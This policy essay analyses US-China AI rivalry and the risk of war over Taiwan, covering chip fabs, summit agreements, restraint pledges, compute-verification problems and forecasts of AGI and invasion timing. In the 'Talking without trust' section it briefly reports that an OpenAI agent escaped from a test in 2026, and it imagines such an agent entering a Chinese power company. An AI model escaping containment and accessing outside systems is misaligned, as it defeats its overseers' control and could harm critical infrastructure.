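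Taiwan also wants to keep its best technology at home. Its parliament passed a law in 2025 that bars TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad and requires government approval for the company's foreign investments, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. TSMC expects to start making chips with its A14 process in Taiwan in 2028, and the law would then allow it to use the previous generation in Arizona. If Taiwan keeps this rule, America will still depend on it for the newest chips, and probably for the engineers who develop them.

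Chip factories in Arizona would also weaken China's motive to stop production in Taiwan. Once American factories could keep US computing power growing during a blockade, China would suffer the same economic damage for a much smaller gain. By the mid-2030s, Taiwan's factories may therefore matter less to both governments' decisions about war, though the older dispute over who should govern the island would remain.

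## Whether Washington and Beijing can lower the risk by agreement

The new factories in Arizona will take most of a decade to make much difference, but an agreement could reduce the danger sooner. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI, set up a channel for AI incidents and improve communication between their armed forces. They have not agreed to limit AI or settled anything about Taiwan.

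### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers only that decision, so a general could still rely on AI to judge whether a radar had detected a real attack. Neither government offered the other a way to check its compliance.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also agreed to new talks on AI safety. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the meeting made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative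 American think tank, saw no structural change in the relationship.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more detail. China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The list includes nothing on Taiwan or chips.

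The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his government uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later neither government had said who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one was sent (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

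### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement, only that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

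*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. An officer who approves a target every two seconds on a computer's recommendation is "involved" in each decision but has little control over it.

The same day, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Declaration toward Peace" with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The three leaders promised to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risks but set no date (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller, so even this vague promise is a small change. The declaration doesn't mention Taiwan (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

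Xi warned Trump in May that their disagreement over Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). He pressed Trump on Taiwan again in Shenzhen. The two governments are still moving apart on technology. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

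### Promising not to use an advantage

A country that fears being overtaken may start a preventive war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways to reduce that fear without asking the United States to give up its lead. Under a strategy of restraint, Washington would try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't "trample" them (use AI to threaten their survival) even if it could.

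Statements alone are easy to make, so Patell and Guest look at signals that involve some sacrifice. They distinguish four kinds, according to when the United States would make the sacrifice. Only the first example in this table is theirs.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would hurt its reputation if broken |
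| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Installing expensive monitoring equipment in its own data centres |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Paying for foreign inspectors every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some of the money back if it keeps its promise | A large deposit held by a neutral country |

An aggressive government could make the same pledge, wait until it had overwhelming power, and then break it. A pledge is therefore convincing only if breaking it would harm the government more than trampling its rival would benefit it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Intentions can also change with the government. The United States will hold three presidential elections before the end of 2036, and a president who intends to keep the pledge can't promise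 that a successor will.

Washington could instead try to make trampling difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Their practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and changing the rules on who in government may use powerful models. The strongest guarantees would depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

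Restraint looks more achievable if Beijing is unsure what AI can do. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI could give any country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that America would get that advantage, and a 40% chance that America would then use it to trample China. The overall risk to China is then 10%. If American pledges halved only the last of these chances, the risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough for Beijing to wait rather than fight a nuclear power. The pledges would also only have to last until China expected to catch up.

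The promise would have to cover private companies, which own the best models. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as part of American state power.

A promise to respect sovereignty has a serious flaw in Taiwan's case, because the two governments disagree about sovereignty over the island. Beijing could say that using AI to defend Taiwan broke the promise, and Washington could reply that it had promised only not to threaten China's survival. A promise that left this unclear might reassure Beijing for years and then make a crisis worse.

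### Being able to wait

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for this to be enough, but thinks it would give them something to build on. Most of his strategy consists of steps America could take alone: keeping up in AI, watching Chinese progress closely, and hiding, dispersing and protecting its data centres so that an attack on them would achieve little.

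A country whose missiles would survive a first strike can wait to see whether a warning is real, because it doesn't have to fire them before they are destroyed. Nuclear planners call a similar idea "riding out" an attack. Similarly, a country that could survive a rival's temporary lead in AI would have less reason to start a war to prevent that lead.

This is nearly the opposite of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on data centres staying exposed to sabotage. If both countries hid and scattered their data centres, neither could easily check whether the other was obeying a limit on AI.

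### Slowing the frontier

On 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for some form of limits. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which is calculated from pretraining loss, as the measure.

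Kaplan replied for Anthropic that laboratories could easily game a limit based on loss. He also argued that such a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, whose gains are largely not reflected in loss. For example, the limit would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 alike, although o3 was far more capable.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

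The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments during the delay, and its competitors can keep training. China is perhaps three to six months behind, so a delay of a few days would do almost nothing to reassure Beijing. The delay is more useful as evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down without being forced to.

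### Who would gain from a limit

Limits on AI would affect the contest between the two countries only if Chinese companies accepted them too, and the two governments would want different kinds of limits. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lag equals about eight points.

| Arrangement | American lead after one year |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 8 points |
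| Both countries stop for the year | 8 points |
| Neither may go beyond today's best American model | 0 |
| Only America stops, for six months | 1 point |

A joint pause would keep China in second place, while a shared limit on AI capability would let it catch up with America in about seven months. That estimate assumes that Chinese laboratories could keep up their pace even without new American models to distil.

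Trump has resisted much weaker measures. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi sounds keener on safeguards, but his call for human control doesn't require China to stop at any particular level. Restraint is also easier for Xi to favour when the United States would have to restrain itself first.

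The American lead in computing power might make a compromise easier. If Parrack is right that this lead matters more than a lead of a few months in model quality, Washington could accept a temporary ceiling on models and still keep most of its advantage. Beijing would probably recognize this too and ask for chips in any agreement.

### Checking that the other side complies

Counting AI models would achieve little, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Chips are easier to count, but finding out what they have been used for is difficult.

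Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. It could finish a banned run in 29 days and process customers' queries for the rest of the year. Satellite photographs might not distinguish the two uses, so inspectors would need records of the work, or equipment on the chips to record it.

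Inspectors would also have to find the chips. The restricted Nvidia chips already in China may be enough to fill 11 data centres of that size. Beijing would have to admit that there are smuggled chips in China before inspectors could count them.

Inspection is risky for the country in the lead, because an inspector who learns enough to judge a model may also learn how to build one. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help to monitor arms control agreements. Such a system could examine a laboratory's records and report only whether the laboratory had broken a rule. But each government would have to trust a system that its rival might have tampered with.

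A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be even harder to check. The relevant software runs in command centres that neither side would open to the other, and an army could change it on the first day of a war.

### Taiwan and chips as bargaining items

Trump has delayed arms for Taiwan to use them as leverage in negotiations, and has allowed sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Beijing therefore has reason to think that both are negotiable.

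Easier access to chips might make China less afraid of falling behind but also shrink the American lead. Concessions on Taiwan would be more dangerous. If Washington said it "opposes" the island's independence in return for Chinese promises on AI, Beijing could later break the promises and keep the benefit. Beijing might also conclude that America was less likely to fight, which could make an attack on Taiwan more likely even if the deal reduced the fear of being overtaken.

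So far the governments have concentrated on easier subjects. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thinks progress on farm trade could build trust before they turn to harder ones (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but farm trade is a much easier subject than superintelligence.

### Talking without trust

Some forms of cooperation need very little trust. If an American AI agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in 2026, and got into a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect an attack. An early warning from Washington would be fairly believable, because a real attacker wouldn't want the victim to find the intruder and shut it out.

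*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials think the talks can also serve American interests by showing Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. China can learn about America in the same way, which may be useful if both would otherwise assume the worst.

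But a channel for AI incidents that is useful in an ordinary year could close in a crisis over Taiwan, when it is most needed. In August 2022 China cancelled talks between senior military commanders because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. It did not agree to resume them until November 2023. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island.

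Critics think Beijing uses talks to gain time. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen describes Xi's goal as "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but it has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and its rare earth exports are still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says in the same article that Beijing has learned to fulfil promises "step by step". Leaving some promises unfulfilled gives it leverage if Washington becomes tougher.

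This is good evidence that Beijing delivers slowly, but weaker evidence that the talks have constrained Washington, because it tightened its chip rules while they continued. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are expected to discuss an extension at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Another delay would suit Washington too if the American lead is growing, but it would help Beijing if China's chipmaking and armed forces are improving faster.

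## How soon the lead could change, and how soon war could come

A truce that only postpones the dispute helps whichever side is getting stronger. Both governments therefore need to estimate when the lead in AI might change and when China might be ready to fight over Taiwan. People have been predicting both dates for years.

### The forecasts of 2017 and 2021

In July 2017 China's State Council published an AI plan that called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, be ahead in some areas by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that China wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to Dawn.

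In March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within ten years if current trends did not change.

Neither deadline has arrived. Both forecasts seemed to overestimate China in 2023, when its laboratories were years behind ChatGPT, but looked more reasonable after DeepSeek cut the gap to months. The commission's warning will be hard to judge even in 2031, because the trends behind it changed when Washington imposed broad chip controls 19 months later. If China is still behind in 2031, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have prompted policies that kept China behind.

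China looks sure to meet the most easily measured target in the 2017 plan, a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports that a research institute under China's industry ministry now expects more than 12 times that. However, the institute defines the industry more broadly, and even an enormous AI industry would not guarantee that China has the best model.

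Forecasts over shorter periods have a mixed record. In November 2024, forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 24% chance that a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the leading American model in February 2025, according to the United Nations University. Forecasters did better on the Metaculus question *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* They put the chance at 81%, and the answer was yes.

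### A brief first place and a lasting lead

A Chinese company could have the top-ranked model for a few weeks without China taking a lasting lead. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese model will reach number one on a major public ranking. To count, the model would have to lead on broad ability and stay on top after routine updates. State of AI thought China was about one release away.

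Traders on the betting site Polymarket were more doubtful. In May 2026, they put the chance of a yes at 9% in the market *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* The answer would be yes if a Chinese model's text score on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) was higher than every other model's at any point before the end of the year. Traders had staked only about $10,000, so the price reflects the views of very few people.

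In October Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index and Google led Arena. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) calls the frontier a race between three companies, all American. UNU's account of the Stanford index says that American and Chinese models have traded the top spot several times since early 2025, but its only example is R1 matching the top American model. *State of AI* found that no Chinese model had yet ranked first on Arena.

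Whether a Chinese model briefly takes first place depends largely on timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about two months behind the best American models, so it would have matched them if American companies had released nothing better in those two months. In the summer of 2026, American companies went about that long without raising the top score. To keep first place, Chinese laboratories would have to stay ahead through several rounds of American releases, which takes far more computing power. A year at the top of several broad rankings would be a reasonable test of a lasting lead.

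Few forecasters expect China to take the lead by 2030. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), Recorded Future judged China unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by then, but said Chinese models might do better than American ones at times and in some sectors.

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that China would lead in 8 of 17 key industries, including large language models, by the end of 2030. This forecast is mostly about price and use, so it is compatible with Recorded Future's, even though the two seem to disagree. According to 凤凰网's *彭博行业研究：到2030年中国将在8个关键行业领先，包括AI大语言模型* (2026), the same analysts expect the two countries to lead AI jointly, with China doing best in low-cost uses, and think American models may keep a slim edge at the frontier.

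There is much less evidence about the 2030s. In October 2025 the forecast on Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024) was 25%, from only 17 people. The largest model may not be the best, although a country that trains it must have a great many chips. Li Cheng forecasts that American dominance will end in 10 to 20 years, a range that starts around 2035.

Business leaders are less reliable forecasters because they want something from governments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. Within hours, he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States. Nvidia was seeking permission at the time to sell better chips in China.

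### When AGI might arrive

A change of lead would matter much more if it came with AGI. Forecasts of AGI differ by more than a decade, partly because forecasters define AGI differently.

According to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), the last of Benaich's nine predictions for the coming year is "AGI 2027". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November 2026 he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, mainly because AI has advanced so fast in mathematics.

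The researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are in between. In a model it published around the end of 2025, one forecaster's assumptions lead to AI taking over programming in 2031 and superintelligence arriving in 2034.

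| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Benaich | AGI | 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project's model | AI takes over programming | 2031 |
| AI Futures Project's model | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

AI's progress in mathematics is strong evidence of how fast it can improve, but mathematics may be an unusually easy case. A computer can check a proof quickly, whereas a new method of training AI has to be tested in experiments that need chips and time.

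Early arrival of AGI would favour the United States, because China needs time to build up its chipmaking. If Erdil's median forecast is right, AGI will come after 2036, and until then the two countries will compete over ordinary AI and how widely each uses it.

### The PLA's target years

Xi has set the PLA goals for 2027, its centenary, and for 2035 and 2049. It is supposed to have largely finished modernising by 2035 and to be a "world-class" force by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. The Pentagon expects "world-class" to mean able to project power worldwide, according to the preface reproduced by Small Wars Journal.

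The year that worries Americans most is 2027. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded US forces in the region, told Congress that China might threaten Taiwan within six years. Two years later the CIA's director, William Burns, said Xi had told the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully (Altman 2026, *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. China has never publicly confirmed the order.

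The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, from December 2025, says the PLA is well on its way to being able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan by 2027 if ordered to, according to Breaking Defense (2025). American forces also treat 2027 as a date for readiness. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October that it was a deadline for his troops' own preparations, not a forecast of war, according to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

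The 2035 goal may matter more for Taiwan than it seems. In *Where There Is No Will*, Hõbepappel (2026) suggests that Xi may have removed China's top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang preferred 2035 to 2027 as the target date for readiness. If Zhang's judgement was sound, the PLA may need most of the next ten years to be ready.

The nearest thing to a political deadline for unification is 2049. Xi describes unification as part of the "national rejuvenation" that China aims to complete by that year. But Xi would be 96 by then, so he would have to act much sooner if he wanted to be remembered for taking Taiwan.

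### What US officials expect

In March 2026, US intelligence agencies said that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no "fixed timeline" for unification. They also said Chinese officials knew an invasion would be extremely challenging and could easily fail, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). Focus Taiwan reported that the agencies expected China to spend 2026 creating the conditions for eventual unification without a war.

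By October, four people familiar with American thinking were saying that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). One reason is Xi's purge of the armed forces, which has left the Central Military Commission with only two active members, including Xi, down from seven. Another is that Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's election in 2028. One official thought that year would be volatile. China might turn to force if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which champions the island's separate identity, won a fourth term in a row.

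The purge can be interpreted in more than one way. Hõbepappel thinks a commission of two people, both with other demanding jobs, is unlikely to start a war, but also considers whether Xi dismissed Zhang in order to start one. Erickson (2026) notes in *Latest Pentagon Report* that the Pentagon found the PLA was still making progress despite the upheaval.

Others think Washington is too relaxed. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the March assessment understates China's strategy for Taiwan. Shugart's *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026) points to years of expensive preparation. China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, built equipment for landing troops without a port, and hardened dozens of air bases.

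Admiral Sam Paparo, the top American commander in the Pacific, said on 5 December that China's confidence was growing. He avoids treating 2027 as a date for war, but said China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in the previous 18 months. Altman also quotes Paparo as saying that China's satellites had increased from 274 in 2021 to more than 1,200. The satellites could matter particularly for AI, because software that finds ships needs images to search.

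These statements conflict less than they seem to. China can be buying ships and missiles quickly while its commanders are in disarray, and Xi can be more confident than before and still prefer to wait. The officials' forecast gives little information about the years after 2028, when the new equipment will be in service and Xi may have replaced the generals.

### The odds of an invasion or a blockade

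Surveys of experts are more useful for comparing kinds of attack than for predicting when one might happen. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, 27% of the American experts thought China was able to carry out an amphibious invasion, and about four in five thought it was able to impose a blockade. In an earlier CSIS survey, 63% called an invasion "possible" within ten years, but an expert could give that answer whether they put the chance at 5% or 60%.

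The figures here come from forecasting sites and date from October 2025 to May 2026. The last column shows the constant yearly risk that would produce each forecast.

| Forecast | What counts | Period | Chance | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | Six months | 1% | 2% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Full-scale invasion | Before 2028 | 12% | 6% |
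| Manifold, about January 2026 | Invasion | By the end of 2027 | 22% | 12% |
| Polymarket, May 2026 | Invasion | By the end of 2027 | 18% | 12% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | 13% |

The first row comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island*. The user casens (2022) wrote the Metaculus question on invasion. The blockade odds come from a related Metaculus question with 90 forecasters, listed on a later copy of casens's question page. The Polymarket price comes from *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* (2026).

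Under one Metaculus question, an invasion counts only if China sends at least 1,000 soldiers to bring the main island under its rule, so a blockade or missile bombardment alone would not qualify. Manifold uses play money, and the author who quoted its 22% figure thought it a bit high and had bet against it.

RAND's forecasters gave the lowest risk even though they counted more kinds of attack than anyone else. This may be because their forecast covered only the following six months. If most of the danger comes after Taiwan's 2028 election, the risk could be low in early 2026 and much higher in 2030. The forecasters may also have been more cautious than others.

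The forecast odds of an invasion have fallen as years have passed without one. On an earlier version of the invasion question, Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), forecasters gave a 20% chance of an invasion before 2028, compared with 12% in October 2025. The forecast for 2035 on the same version was 41%, or about 5% a year.

### War before AGI

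*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters mostly leave out a Taiwan war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. If their scenarios include Taiwan, China acts because of American AI. In one scenario, China blockades the island in 2034, and only after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. But slower growth and an ageing population may persuade Beijing that the next few years are its best chance, and Xi, who is 73, may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

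The argument gets stronger the later AGI arrives. At a steady risk of 3% a year, the chance of war before AGI is about 11% if AGI comes at the end of 2030 and 34% if it comes at the end of 2040.

The essay's author originally wrote that forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, called this misleading, and the author changed the text to say that only some of them expected this. The author also accepted that a median in the early 2030s leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date.

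Other readers thought the essay neglected what Taiwan might do. Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons programme until American pressure ended it in the late 1980s, and one reader suggested that it could start another. A second reader replied that China would very probably go to war if it found out. A programme meant to deter war could therefore make it come sooner, whatever was happening in AI.

A war that began for older reasons might still affect how AI is developed. The essay warns that leaders could recognize the importance of AGI during the fighting, then start secret projects with little room for safety research. One reader added that if the war left the two countries with similar amounts of computing power, neither could risk slowing down, even after finding that its AI was unsafe.

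### Putting the two risks together

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of war over Taiwan is 3% a year and the risk of a lasting change of lead is 5% a year, both constant for ten years. The first number is between the RAND and Metaculus figures, and the second gives a 39% chance of a change of lead within ten years.

Together the two risks come to 8% a year, so the chance that neither event has happened after t years is e^(−0.08t), which is 45% after ten years. War accounts for three of the eight percentage points, so it comes first in three-eighths of the other 55% of cases. The chance that war comes first within ten years is therefore about 21%, and the chance that the change of lead comes first is about 34%.

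| Yearly risk of war | Yearly risk of a change of lead | War first | Change first | Neither in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| 3% | 5% | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| 12% | 5% | 58% | 24% | 18% |
| 3% | 10% | 17% | 56% | 27% |

The results depend heavily on the risk of war, forecasts of which differ by a factor of six, and much less on timing within the ten years. If the lead could not change for the first five years, while China built up its chipmaking, and then had a 10% chance of changing each year, war would come first in 23% of cases and the change of lead in 32%.

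The calculation also treats the two risks as independent, which they aren't. A change of lead could make war more likely. If it tripled the risk of war from 3% to 9% a year, the chance of war within the ten years would rise from 26% to 34%. The table would not show this increase, because it counts only whichever event comes first.

A declining state may also fight before the lead changes because it expects the change. Such a war would count as "war first", even though the expected change in the AI lead helped cause it. War could also change the lead by stopping chip production in Taiwan, or prevent a change by cutting China off from foreign chips and machines.

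A US president who sold China more chips and seemed less willing to defend Taiwan would make both a Chinese lead in AI and an attack on Taiwan more likely. An agreement to limit AI might reduce both risks, but Metaculus forecasters saw only a 7% chance of a formal one before 2029. If American models began to improve themselves quickly, China would be less likely to take the lead but would have more reason to attack while it still could.
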